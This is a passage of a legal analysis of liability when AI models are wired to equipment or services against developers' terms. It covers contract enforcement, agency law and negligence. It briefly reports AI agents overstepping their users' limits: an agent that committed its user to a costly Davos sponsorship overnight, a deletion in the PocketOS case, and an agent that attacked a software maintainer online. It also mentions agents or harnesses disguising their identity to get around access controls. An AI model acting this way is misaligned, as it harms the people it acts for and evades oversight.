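If the developer's terms forbid a use, that use is a breach of contract. The developer could then claim damages, but only for its own loss, and it usually has none until an injured person sues or the press reports on the misuse.

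Suspension is often more useful because the developer does not have to prove any loss. Anthropic can suspend a customer if it reasonably believes the customer is breaking its usage policy. To end the contract for a serious breach, it must give the customer 30 days' notice and a chance to fix the breach in that time.

Terms also shift legal costs to the customer. Anthropic's customers must defend the company against outsiders' claims related to use that violates its policy, and pay any resulting judgment. They have the same duty for claims related to their inputs, which could include whatever a harness sends to the model. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement required this for any claim related to a customer's application, even if the customer had followed every rule. Under that wording, whether a boiler counts as a sensitive area would matter much less, because the contractor's system was an application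 either way.

Under the liability cap, a contractor that blames Anthropic for a bad output can recover at most the fees it paid in the previous twelve months, which may be very little for a small firm. The cap does not apply to the indemnity the contractor owes Anthropic, so a small contractor can owe far more than it could recover. However, Anthropic can collect only as much as the contractor's assets and insurance cover.

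Finally, a developer's terms can be used as evidence for or against it. A ban on safety-critical control suggests that the developer did not intend its model to run a boiler, but also that it expected somebody to try. Anthropic would find it difficult to argue that nobody could have foreseen dangerous heat, because it listed heating elements among the hazards and required its customers to limit temperature. A developer that leaves out such terms avoids creating this evidence, but it also gives integrators no warning, and a tenant's lawyer would point that out.

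### Who the terms bind

Anthropic says its usage policy applies to everyone who submits inputs to its services, including the end users of other companies' products. The tenant submitted no inputs and, not being a party to the contract, is not bound by it. A liability cap between the developer and the contractor cannot reduce what a court awards the tenant, and an arbitration clause between them cannot stop the tenant from suing in court.

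The building's owner uses the finished system, but if only the contractor opened an account, only the contractor promised the indemnity. The developer would need some other legal ground to recover from the owner. An investigator should check whether the contractor passed on the developer's rules in its own agreement with the owner, because an owner who received the temperature rule in writing would find it harder to claim not to have known about it.

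Courts sometimes refuse to enforce terms even between the parties. A customer may never have agreed to them, for example because the company put them behind an inconspicuous link and never asked the customer to click to accept. California law, which governs Anthropic's contracts with most customers outside Europe, also allows courts to reject a term as *unconscionable*, meaning that the company obtained agreement unfairly and the term is unreasonably one-sided. Businesses find this harder to prove than consumers do.

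Section 1668 of California's Civil Code also invalidates contracts that exempt someone from responsibility for their own fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's Supreme Court held that this prevents a company even from capping damages for wilful injury. But businesses can generally still limit what they owe each other for carelessness.

It is less certain that a customer must indemnify the developer for the developer's own carelessness. Anthropic's contract removes the customer's duty to pay to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of the agreement. That list omits ordinary negligence, but Californian courts are often reluctant to apply a general indemnity to the protected party's own active negligence unless it clearly says so. If the tenant proved that the developer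 had noticed the boiler and done nothing, the contractor would have a reasonable argument against paying the developer's share.

Few of these arguments may produce a public ruling, because Anthropic and OpenAI both send disputes with business customers to private arbitration. The tenant's claim could go before a jury while the developer and the contractor argue in private about what "high-risk" means. Anthropic's contract also states that neither side counts as its drafter, which is meant to displace the usual rule that courts read an unclear term against whoever wrote it.

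### Detection and cut-off

According to the history at the end of its usage policies, OpenAI had an "App Review" process by March 2022, in which customers had to say what they were building. In October 2022 it stopped making programmers wait for approval after they submitted an application, and on 9 November it dropped registration in favour of "a combination of automated and manual methods". Under the old process, a contractor would have had to describe the boiler project or lie about it. A developer that relies on monitoring has to work out from the traffic that the system controls a boiler, which is hard when the tool is called "update_value".

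Google similarly uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for signs of misuse, according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* page. It also logs paying Gemini API customers' prompts and responses for a limited period to find violations. Closer monitoring exposes more of customers' confidential data. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced Private Safety Processing, which The American Bazaar's *OpenAI unveils new safety system to prevent misuse of customer data* (2026) describes as a way to detect misuse while protecting that data.

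An easier option for Anthropic is to ask its business customers, who must cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify who they are and how they use the service. A developer that saw a suspicious tool description could use this right to find out what the tool controls. A court might question why a developer with that right and a good reason to use it had not asked.

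A developer that suspects a violation has several choices short of termination. Anthropic may warn a customer or slow its access before suspending it. Anthropic promises reasonable efforts to give written notice of a suspension, but does not promise to give it in advance. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement promised reasonable efforts to notify the customer beforehand unless prompt action was necessary. OpenAI's current policy allows appeals.

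Cutting off a model that runs equipment can itself be dangerous. If a harness stops receiving instructions, a boiler may stay at its last setting. Anthropic requires equipment to hold a safe state when the connection fails, which addresses this risk only if the customer has complied. A customer who has ignored the other safety conditions may well have ignored this one too. Anthropic disclaims liability to the customer for the consequences of a suspension, but that disclaimer would not bind a tenant scalded after the cut-off. A developer that knows its model is controlling a boiler in use should therefore warn the operator where it can.

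A banned customer may come back under another name. Anthropic forbids returning through a new account, a borrowed one or somebody else's access. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement prohibited trading in API keys, the credentials that give software access to its models. Since 20 November 2026, services that resell direct access to OpenAI's models have also needed its approval, which closes one route around a ban. These rules make it easier to show that a returning customer acted deliberately. They do much less to stop someone who registers a new company with a new payment card, and nothing to stop a customer who moves to a competitor, as the builder of the rifle could have done.

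Terms are even harder to enforce when users download the weights. Meta's licence allows it to terminate the agreement if a user breaks the terms. The user must then delete the model, but Meta has to rely on the user to do so. Someone who obtained the weights from a third party may never have accepted the licence. For this kind of model, the terms mostly matter after an accident, as evidence and as grounds for suing any user who can be identified.

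### The restrictions on outside harnesses

In 2026 Anthropic also restricted the software some customers could use to access its models. It sells access mainly through fixed-price monthly subscriptions for individuals and usage-based pricing for businesses. Some people had connected outside harnesses to their subscriptions, so that an agent could work through the night at a price set for a person typing prompts.

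According to the website AI Hackers, Anthropic broke a number of these harnesses in January 2026 by restricting logins to block tools that posed as Claude Code, its own programming harness. The AI Report's *Anthropic Clarifies Terms for Third-Party AI Agents, Impacting OpenClaw Users* describes a further change, effective 18 February, to the consumer terms on how users may connect through outside agents such as OpenClaw, the software behind the attack on Scott Shambaugh. Both are minor secondary sources, but Anthropic's current policy confirms the substance of the rule. The policy forbids anyone to provide access to Claude by sending other people's requests through a consumer subscription or by disguising which software is making the requests.

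The ban on using subscriptions looks mainly commercial. It depends on how the user logs in and pays, not on what the harness can do. A customer who pays per use can give an agent the same access to email, files and bank accounts without breaking this rule. If Anthropic had mainly been worried about that access, it would have had more reason to restrict it for everyone.

The ban on disguise has a better safety argument than the subscription rule. A company watching for misuse needs to know which software is sending requests, because a pattern that is normal for its own programming tool may be alarming from an unknown harness. Claude Code's controls also don't protect anyone if another program only uses its name. Safety and cost probably both played a part in the rules, with cost explaining more of the subscription rule. In a lawsuit, an operator's breach of the subscription rule would be weak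 evidence of negligence, since how the operator pays doesn't change the damage an agent does.

### When the website refuses the agent

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, unlike in the usual dispute, the agent's developer and the customer both wanted the agent to have access, and the owner of the system it acted on objected. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet whose agent can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon sued in federal court in California in November 2025 under federal and state laws against unauthorized computer access, and accused Perplexity of disguising its agent as an ordinary Chrome browser.

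In March 2026 the court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial, barring Comet's agent from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. The judge found strong evidence that the agent had its users' permission but not Amazon's. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had similarly held that users' consent was not enough once Facebook had told a company to stay out. Later that month the Ninth Circuit put the Amazon injunction on hold while it considered Perplexity's request for a longer pause. Neither order is a final ruling on the dispute.

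The case also shows why the owner of an actuator may be in a stronger position than the developer of a model. A developer whose customer misuses its model relies mainly on a contract. A website's owner may be able to use computer-access laws even against a company that never accepted its terms, if the owner has clearly refused the company entry. A company that made a hot-water controller and ran its online service could send the contractor such a refusal. Its position would be much weaker if it knew about the model and kept accepting the model's commands.

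### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Most integrators accept a developer's terms as written, but the US Department of Defense had enough bargaining power to demand changes. Anthropic prohibited the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and it refused to remove these restrictions. According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), the Pentagon responded on 27 February 2026 by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. The entry rates the change as highly negative for users, including federal agencies and defence contractors.

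Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's action, which rested on two laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer confirmed in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

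OpenAI reached an agreement with the same department. Its statement on the deal listed three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI claimed that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, and criticised other laboratories for relying mainly on usage policies. The comparison needs caution because OpenAI was promoting its own contract over a competitor's. Its point about usage policies is sound, though, because a written ban does nothing to stop a customer willing to break it. OpenAI (2026), in a statement published by Amnesty International, described combining restrictions on customers with safeguards built into the models.

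Anthropic could not make the Pentagon accept its limits, but its experience suggests that a developer can keep them if it is prepared to lose the customer and suffer the consequences. The appeals court's majority also accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That is a problem for any developer that wants to enforce its terms on a government, because enforcement depends on keeping some control over the model after the sale.

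The dispute also shows that the published policy may not be the one that applied. Anthropic reserves the right to agree to different restrictions with certain government customers, and OpenAI grants case-by-case exceptions to approved partners. A private contract could permit a use that the company's public policy appears to forbid, so an investigator should ask for any negotiated terms before calling a connection unauthorized.

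### Do developers ban uses only to avoid paying?

A sceptic could argue that developers write broad bans, seldom enforce them, and cite them after an accident to blame the customer. Several facts support this. A ban is easy to write, and breaking it can oblige the customer to indemnify the developer. OpenAI dropped the registration process through which it would have learned of many forbidden projects in advance. Anthropic's contract says that failing to enforce a right does not waive it, so the company could ignore a violation for years and still rely on the ban later. Google gives smart-home control as an example of what its models can do, but under its terms, customers who connect its robotics models to hardware do so "completely at your own risk".

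A term can protect both the developer and the public. A contractor who read Anthropic's rule on temperature would know to install a limit that the model cannot override, and that limit would have kept the tenant from being scalded. It is also unclear how often developers enforce their bans, because most suspensions are private. The rifle became well known largely because its builder had posted a video. The Pentagon dispute is better evidence that Anthropic is sincere about its terms, since a company that wanted only to avoid liability could have dropped two restrictions and kept its customer. But the dispute is evidence only about those two restrictions, and Anthropic's willingness to fight over autonomous weapons does not show that it was checking whether customers had connected its model to boilers.

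The sceptic's argument is therefore stronger for some terms than others. A precise condition that a competent integrator can follow deserves more weight than a ban on anything "safety-critical", especially if the developer checks for violations and acts on what it finds. A developer has a much weaker claim to have kept its model away from a use if it advertises that use in its guides, forbids it in its terms and ignores the reports it receives. Some lawmakers have addressed the question, and Colorado now has rules on the legal effect of use policies and indemnities. Elsewhere, a court deciding whether a developer was serious about a ban could start with the developer's records of how many customers it has questioned or cut off for breaking it.

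## Testing for authority under agency law

A developer's terms show what it refused to allow, but an injured person may still argue that the customer was acting for the developer, making the developer liable for what the customer did. Courts test that argument under agency law, the rules for deciding when one person's act counts as another's. American judges usually begin with the *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of American court decisions by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Restatement does not bind courts by itself, but judges cite it often.

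A judge would normally ask whether the two sides had an agency relationship, and then whether the agent had authority for the act or the principal approved it later. In *Knapp v. Sage Payment Solutions, Inc.* (2018), the federal court for the Northern District of California considered ordinary agency, apparent authority and ratification in turn. A claimant who fails on one theory may still succeed on another.

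### The model as an instrument

The model itself cannot be anyone's agent, because the law requires an agent to be a person, meaning a human being, a company or another body that can hold rights and owe duties. Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* quotes the official comment to section 1.04 of the Restatement, under which a computer program "is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". The comment describes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

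In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement as its Reporter, compares such a program to a typewriter or a fax machine. In her view, a user remains responsible for a program's dealings even if it malfunctions in a way that neither the user nor the designer expected. She rejects the comparison between a malfunctioning program and an employee on a *frolic*, an errand that serves no purpose of the employer's and for which the employer can sometimes escape liability.

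After an unsanctioned connection, the integrator or the deployer is normally the one using the instrument. The developer supplied the instrument, and hosting the model on its own computers does not make the developer the one using it to heat a building.

This rule has a clearer effect in contract than in tort. If a firm's software accepts an offer, the firm may be bound by a contract. If the software injures someone, the firm cannot blame the software as though it were a separate wrongdoer, but the victim usually still has to prove that the firm was careless in choosing, setting up or supervising it. The victim's task is easier if a human boiler attendant carelessly overheats the water, because the employer is vicariously liable. If a model does the attendant's job, the victim can have a harder case, because there may be no careless employee whose wrong the employer must answer for.

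In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The airline's chatbot had told a bereaved customer that he could buy a ticket and claim the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund. It argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

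Air Canada said it would comply with the decision, which binds no other court. The tribunal found the airline itself at fault for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information that someone reasonably relies on, so it did not need to treat the chatbot as the airline's agent. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, call this kind of failure the "errant tool problem", in which software goes beyond what its user wanted.

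### Assent and control

If the model cannot be an agent, only the people and firms around it can be. Under section 1.01, the principal must show that it wants the agent to act on its behalf and under its control, and the agent must agree. Kleinberger (2011), in *Introductory Concepts in the Law of Agency*, notes that this consent may be informal or implied. The two sides can therefore create an agency without using the word, and a clause denying the agency is not decisive if their conduct shows otherwise.

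A customer who buys access to a model normally meets neither requirement, because it uses the model for its own business and the developer does not direct its work. A usage policy does not necessarily change this, even one as detailed as Anthropic's rules for equipment that can injure people. A car-hire company, for example, can forbid off-road driving without becoming the principal of everyone who rents a car. A claimant could still argue that the policy is a form of control, and the argument would be stronger if the developer also chose the customer's projects, prescribed how to carry out each installation and could give new instructions during the work.

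A financial tie does not create an agency relationship either. DeMott discusses *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), in which a commercial sponsor had given $8,000 to the operator of a website that published an allegedly defamatory message. All the judges agreed that the sponsor was not liable for the operator's actions, because the sponsorship agreement gave it no right to control what the website published. The sponsor may have expected to benefit, but so does nearly everyone who signs a contract. A developer that earns fees from a customer's project is in much the same position.

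A customer who breaks the developer's terms is even harder to describe as the developer's agent, since the customer has ignored the only control the developer tried to exercise. But the breach is not conclusive, because an agent who disobeys is still an agent. If other facts showed that the customer was working for the developer, the terms would only limit the customer's authority.

The integrator may well be an agent of the deployer, for instance if a building's owner picks the model, approves the model's instructions and can change the integrator's work at any time. A contractor can also be an agent for a single task, such as opening an account with the developer on the owner's behalf and with the owner's permission. The owner would then usually be a party to the developer's terms, including any promise to cover the developer's legal costs, and the developer could have a claim against the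 owner even if the owner had never read them.

### Actual authority and subagents

An agent has *actual authority* if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it to take the action. No principal can spell out everything, so actual authority includes whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to require. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent who must send a document overnight for no more than $100. The agent can choose the courier, but if it spends $150, it may have to pay the extra $50 itself.

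If a developer has banned a connection, no one can reasonably believe that the developer wanted it. If the developer never thought of the use, there is no ban, but the claimant still needs some sign that the developer wanted the customer to act on its behalf. The developer's silence about a use, such as running a pottery kiln, is not such a sign.

Actual authority is easier to prove inside the integrator's firm. If a manager tells a programmer to put a building's heating under the model's control, the programmer has authority to write the harness. An employee who uses a password issued for testing to connect a model to the live database probably lacks that authority.

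Integrators often pass work on to others. A *subagent* is a person an agent appoints to do part of the principal's work, and the agent is responsible to the principal for that person's conduct. An agent needs actual or apparent authority to make the appointment. If the contractor was the owner's agent and had permission to hire a programmer, the programmer could be a subagent of the owner. The developer would not become one just by selling access, because it never agreed to act for the owner. An AI system that hands a task to another does not appoint a subagent either, because neither is a person.

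### The partner badge

*Apparent authority* protects outsiders who were misled. It exists when an outsider reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for a principal, and that belief can be traced to something the principal said or did. The supposed agent's own claims are not enough. A contractor cannot bind a developer just by telling a building owner "the developer has approved this."

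Suppose, however, that the developer's website lists the contractor as a "certified partner". The developer has now said something about the contractor, but DeMott's account of *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006) suggests that an outsider could reasonably infer only a limited amount from it. Albert Arillotta used a Recovery Express email address to order old railcars, took them away, and paid with a cheque for $115,757.36 that bounced. The seller sued Recovery Express, which had given Arillotta the address. The court ruled for the company because the address showed some association with it, but not authority to make the purchase. Otherwise, even a night watchman with company email could have bound the company to a large purchase. The court thought business cards and headed stationery were equally weak evidence.

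A badge that only shows that the contractor has passed a course suggests that the contractor knows how to use the model. As with the business card, an owner could not reasonably infer from it that the contractor may grant exceptions to the developer's terms.

A job title can imply more authority. In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison* (1917), another case DeMott discusses, a record company's agent hired singers for recitals that compared their live voices with recordings. The company had privately told him to promise payment only out of each recital's revenue, but he promised payment without that condition, as was normal in the music business. The company had to honour the promise because the singers could reasonably assume that he had the usual powers of someone in his position. If a developer named the contractor its regional representative and sent him to approve installations, a building owner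 could probably rely on his approval of the boiler, despite any private limits the developer had set.

A developer that ends the partnership should also remove the badge. Under section 3.11, ending actual authority does not by itself end apparent authority, which lasts until outsiders can no longer reasonably believe that the actual authority continues.

*Estoppel* covers some cases in which the developer made no such statement. Under section 2.05, a person can be liable to someone who justifiably changed position because they believed a transaction was on that person's account, if the person caused the belief intentionally or carelessly, or knew of it and didn't take reasonable steps to correct it. So if a developer learns that a contractor is selling boiler systems in the developer's name and does nothing, an owner who pays for one may have a claim. The owner must have relied on the false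 belief, so neither estoppel nor apparent authority would normally help a tenant who had never heard of the developer.

### The Davos sponsorship

These rules work very differently for a human assistant and for software, as an incident in 2026 shows. Yao, citing a *New York Times* report from March, describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent contacted people connected with the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. By morning it had agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

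A human assistant would probably have lacked actual authority. Someone asked to arrange meetings might reasonably pay for a coffee, but not commit the employer to a five-figure sponsorship. To prove apparent authority, the businessman would need to show something Heyneman himself had done, and allowing an assistant to write from his account might not be enough after *CSX*. If Heyneman was not bound by the deal, the businessman could probably sue the assistant for wrongly implying he had authority. If Heyneman had to pay, he could sue the assistant for disobeying him.

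Under DeMott's approach, the software's messages count as Heyneman's own. A court would then ask whether a reasonable recipient would have taken them as his agreement. If so, he might owe the money even though he never wanted the deal, and he would have no assistant to sue. He could not easily avoid liability by arguing that nobody had reviewed the messages. DeMott notes that the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that most American states have adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as an automated means that can act without an individual's review. The Act's official commentary calls such a program a tool of its user.

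Yao would be more lenient toward Heyneman. He compares the user to a client who hires an independent contractor and specifies only the result. In his view, a general request for meetings should not authorize a major payment, and a firm that let the software make financial commitments without spending limits or a request for confirmation may have to bear the loss. A user who knowingly gave the software unrestricted power to sign contracts would share the blame.

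Yao's rule seems fairer when the maker advertised the software as a safe assistant. But it could surprise the person on the other side, who received what looked like a serious acceptance and could not have known that the sender was asleep. No court has ruled on the incident, and judging it would require the wording of both the request and the messages. Heyneman's later payment does not show that he accepted the sponsorship, because he paid a much smaller sum to attend.

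### Whether silence or revenue can ratify

*Ratification* is a principal's later approval of an unauthorized act, which makes the act binding. Its limits matter when a developer discovers a forbidden connection and keeps charging for it.

The Ninth Circuit's *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc* (2018) concerned an unlawful text message advertising loans. AC Referral had sent it while finding customers for Click Media, which passed them to another marketing company, LeadPile, and ultimately to three lenders. Flemming Kristensen, who received the message, argued that Click Media, LeadPile and the lenders had all ratified it by accepting customers without checking how AC Referral found them.

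The court rejected the claim against LeadPile and the lenders because only an act that someone does, or claims to do, on another's behalf can be ratified. AC Referral had never been their agent or claimed to be, and it had not heard of them. AC Referral was an agent of Click Media, but Click Media did not know that the messages were unlawful. Its contract with AC Referral allowed advertising by text and required AC Referral to obey the law. The court held that text advertising was so common that knowing about it would not have led a reasonable person to investigate.

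A principal who disregards a warning can lose the protection of not having known the facts. In an example the court took from the Restatement, an agent acquires a chandelier for a principal, who knows it was removed from an old building but approves the acquisition without inspecting it. The principal therefore takes the risk that the chandelier needs expensive rewiring.

Other authorities also treat knowledge as central to ratification. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Ratification*, requires the principal to make "a conscious and affirmative decision" to approve the act with full knowledge of the relevant events. Justia's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification* reproduces California's instruction and quotes a 1959 decision requiring knowledge of all the material facts even when ratification is implied. But a principal who has that knowledge can ratify by conduct. Page's *The Law Of Contracts*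 treats someone who knowingly keeps the benefits of an unauthorized contract as having ratified it.

The Ninth Circuit took a broader view in *Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds* (2019), which concerned calls by debt collectors who were ultimately recovering money for USA Funds. The trial court had found no agency relationship between the collectors and the company. According to FMG Law, the appeals court nevertheless ruled, by two votes to one, that a jury could consider whether USA Funds had ratified the calls. A claimant would cite *Henderson* against a developer who relied on *Kristensen*. But the collectors were recovering USA Funds' debts, whereas a contractor who installs a boiler system is doing its own business.

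A developer therefore does not ratify an outsider's grant of power merely by staying silent or collecting revenue. Suppose a tenant writes to the developer that its model is running the boiler, and the developer keeps billing the contractor. The developer now knows about the use and earns income from it, but the contractor never claimed to act for the developer, and the money is payment for access to the model, not proceeds of a deal made in the developer's name. The result could change if the contractor had sold the system "on behalf of" the developer, and the developer kept its share of the price after learning what the contractor had promised.

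If the developer features the building on its website as a success story, it may similarly have given up its right to object to the use, and the page would be good evidence of what it knew. Featuring the building ratifies the installation only if the contractor purported to act for the developer and the developer knew the material facts or ignored an obvious warning. An engineer's note that the controller had no temperature limit could be such a warning. Even if the web page and the billing do not create an agency, they can support a claim that the developer was itself negligent.

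### Liability for an agent's torts

Even if agency is proven, the principal is not liable for everything the agent does. H2O's *Tort Liability* (2025), part of a free online casebook, explains that an agent is always liable for its own torts. Section 7.03 of the Restatement lists the grounds on which a victim can also claim against the principal, and sections 7.04 to 7.08 set out the conditions.

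| Ground | Developer, for a customer's act | Integrator, for its staff or subcontractors |
|---|---|---|
| Actual authority or ratification (7.04) | Only if the customer was its agent and it authorized or approved the conduct | Likely if it ordered the harmful connection |
| Careless selection, training or supervision (7.05) | Only if it was carrying on its own activity through the customer | Likely if it gave dangerous work to someone it should have known was unfit |
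| A duty that the principal cannot delegate (7.06) | Only if it already owed the victim such a duty | Possible if statute or case law gives it such a duty |
| Employment (7.07) | No, unless it controlled how the customer worked | Yes, for employees acting within the scope of their work |
| Apparent authority (7.08) | Possible if it made the customer look authorized and the customer misled someone | Possible if its representative misled a client |

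In the scalding case, the developer would probably not be liable as a principal, because the contractor bought access for its own business, ignored the developer's ban and never claimed to represent it. The contractor used the model as its instrument, so it is liable for its own carelessness and that of the employee who wrote the harness. The owner did not employ the contractor, but could be liable for choosing it carelessly or for directing the dangerous part of the work. The tenant may have an easier claim against the owner under section 7.06, because courts in many states hold that hiring a contractor does not relieve landlords of their duty to keep a building safe. The owner would then be liable for the contractor's carelessness even if the contractor had an excellent reputation.

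### When the software vendor is the agent

Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that its tools discriminated against him by race, age and disability. He sued Workday rather than the employers that had turned him down, claiming that Workday was their agent. The usual argument is the reverse, that customers were agents of the software company.

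American employment-discrimination statutes cover an employer's agents as well as the employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in northern California rejected the theory that Workday was an "employment agency" but allowed the claim that it was an agent. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that she allowed the claim because employers had plausibly delegated to Workday their traditional task of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. The alleged agent was Workday, the company, and Judge Lin did not hold that an algorithm can be an agent.

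The case is still in progress. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age claims to proceed on behalf of a group (Maynard Nexsen, *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*). It has also approved a notice to potential members and ordered Workday to hand over its customer list (SGR Law, *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire*). *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) dates the third amended complaint to 27 March 2026. By early July, Judge Lin had largely denied Workday's latest attempt to dismiss the amended claims (Fellows, 2026, *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*). In these rulings the court has decided what Mobley may try to prove, but not whether Workday was an agent or discriminated.

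The comparison with Workday would be weak if a tenant's lawyer argued that the contractor had delegated the choice of water temperature to the developer, whose hosted model made that choice. Workday offered its tools for the task that employers gave it, while the developer had refused to let its model control dangerous equipment and so never agreed to take on the task. The tenant would also gain little by winning the point. Mobley needs agency because the statutes he relies on cover only certain kinds of defendant, but the tenant could sue the developer for negligence without proving that it was anyone's agent.

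### What agency law offers AI

Scholars disagree about whether rules for human representatives are useful for software that cannot consent, own money or fear dismissal. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses them mainly to diagnose problems. He imagines a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website, without saying which methods are acceptable, whether the agent must report back, or whether it may pass work to other agents. Lawyers have long experience with such gaps in a principal's knowledge and instructions. But Kolt doubts that the usual remedies, such as bonuses, monitoring and lawsuits, will work on AI agents, which may act too quickly and on too large a scale for a person to monitor, and for reasons nobody can interpret. He argues for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible and assign liability.

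In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) are more optimistic about engineering. They oppose applying agency law directly to software and treat it as a list of harms to avoid. An *API* (an interface through which programs exchange requests) can block an action before it happens, whereas a human agent may exceed their authority and face a penalty afterwards. They also want developers to train AI agents in loyalty, so that a shopping agent does not favour a seller that pays the agent's maker.

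Their approach works well if the owner of the interface has set sensible limits. But in the PocketOS case, Railway's older interface carried out the deletion at once, and the hot-water controller accepts any temperature. A developer has little control over either, so for unsanctioned connections the advice is more useful to integrators and equipment makers than to developers.

Yao goes further than Desai and Riedl in applying the old rules. When the software chooses an unauthorized means to the user's goal, as in Davos, he uses the test for independent contractors. When it pursues a new goal that the user never accepted, he treats this as a frolic, which ends the user's vicarious liability and makes the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

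This would change the law, since DeMott and the Restatement treat the software as the user's instrument throughout. It also fits unsanctioned connections poorly. Software cannot be sued as a human contractor or wayward employee can, so Yao has to find a company to sue in its place. He would usually hold responsible whoever gave the system its powers without adequate limits. For the boiler, that is the contractor, not the company that trained the model. If a court automatically chose the developer, a contractor could add a dangerous tool and leave the developer liable, even though the developer had forbidden it.

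Powell would make autonomous systems legal persons, either directly or by putting them in control of a limited liability company. He argues that the Restatement's drafters had simpler programs in mind, and stresses that their comment describes the position only "at present". Modern AI agents are more capable than the programs of 2006, but being able to sue one would do little for a victim unless it had money. A company under a model's control could have an empty bank account, and its creators might set it up for that reason. Powell's proposal would help an injured tenant only if legislators also required such companies to hold assets or insurance.

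### When no principal can be found

Agency law works best when people deal with each other through a representative, because the outsider can ask whom the representative works for and check its authority before signing. A stranger who is scalded or defamed gets no chance to check. Scott Shambaugh, the software maintainer whom an AI agent attacked online, made no deal with the agent and did not rely on its authority. He needed to know who was running it, but the operator stayed anonymous.

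If investigators cannot identify the operator, a court that treats the model as an instrument can conclude only that some unknown person is responsible. The same problem arises if someone installs a downloaded model on equipment and disappears, or if the contractor is known but bankrupt. A court cannot shift the loss to the developer under agency law just because the developer is the only solvent company. It still needs evidence that the developer had agreed to be represented and had a right of control.

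*Machines Without Principals* uses HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, to consider a more extreme possibility. Once HAL turns against the crew, it is hard to say whose agent HAL is, and the article suggests that courts may need a basis for liability other than agency. Most victims of unsanctioned connections already need another basis. They can claim that the developer, the integrator or the equipment's maker was itself careless or supplied a defective product, and neither claim requires showing that the AI had a principal.

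## Testing for fault and defect under tort and product liability law

An injured third party suing for negligence or a defective product will usually have the easiest case against the integrator and the deployer, because they chose to make the connection and were best placed to make it safe.

### Reasonable care by the integrator and the deployer

American courts often judge a precaution by comparing its burden with the harm it would probably prevent. Under Judge Learned Hand's formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a person who omits a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the size of the loss. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, sees no need to replace this test for AI. He argues that using an AI system does not raise the ordinary standard of care, and that a court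 should ask whether it was reasonable to rely on that system for that task with that much supervision.

When a model is connected to equipment, the burden of taking precautions is often small. A programmer can add a maximum value to a harness in minutes, while the harm may be a severe burn or the loss of a company's records. A court could expect a careful integrator to consider at least the following precautions.

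| Precaution | Hot-water system | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow credential | The key can change the temperature but not the safety settings | The token can change web addresses but not delete data |
| Limit in the actuator | The controller refuses dangerous temperatures | The host delays every deletion |
| Human confirmation | A caretaker approves any unusual increase | A programmer approves any deletion |
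| Testing | The integrator feeds the harness false sensor readings before tenants use the water | The integrator runs the agent on a copy, with no live credentials in reach |
| Logs | The harness records every reading, request and command | The harness records every command and the token it used |

Some of these precautions can replace others. If the controller blocks dangerous temperatures, a caretaker's approval adds little protection. Setting the limit also takes some expertise. Building managers often store water hot enough to kill Legionella bacteria and mix in cold water before it reaches the taps, so a low maximum on the storage tank could let the bacteria grow.

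Human confirmation works only if people pay attention. Herbosch discusses "alert fatigue", in which people who must constantly override warnings stop noticing the ones that matter. A caretaker who approves forty harmless changes a day will probably approve a dangerous one too. An integrator should therefore require confirmation only for acts that are irreversible or could injure someone, and rely on fixed limits for other acts.

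Yao proposes a similar list, which he calls a "Reasonable Agent" standard. The system should check its plans against its constraints, disclose uncertainty, confirm important steps with the user while it runs, and keep a log that investigators can use. Yao assigns these duties to the developer, but after an unsanctioned connection most of them fit the integrator better, because a developer cannot add a confirmation step to a harness it has never seen.

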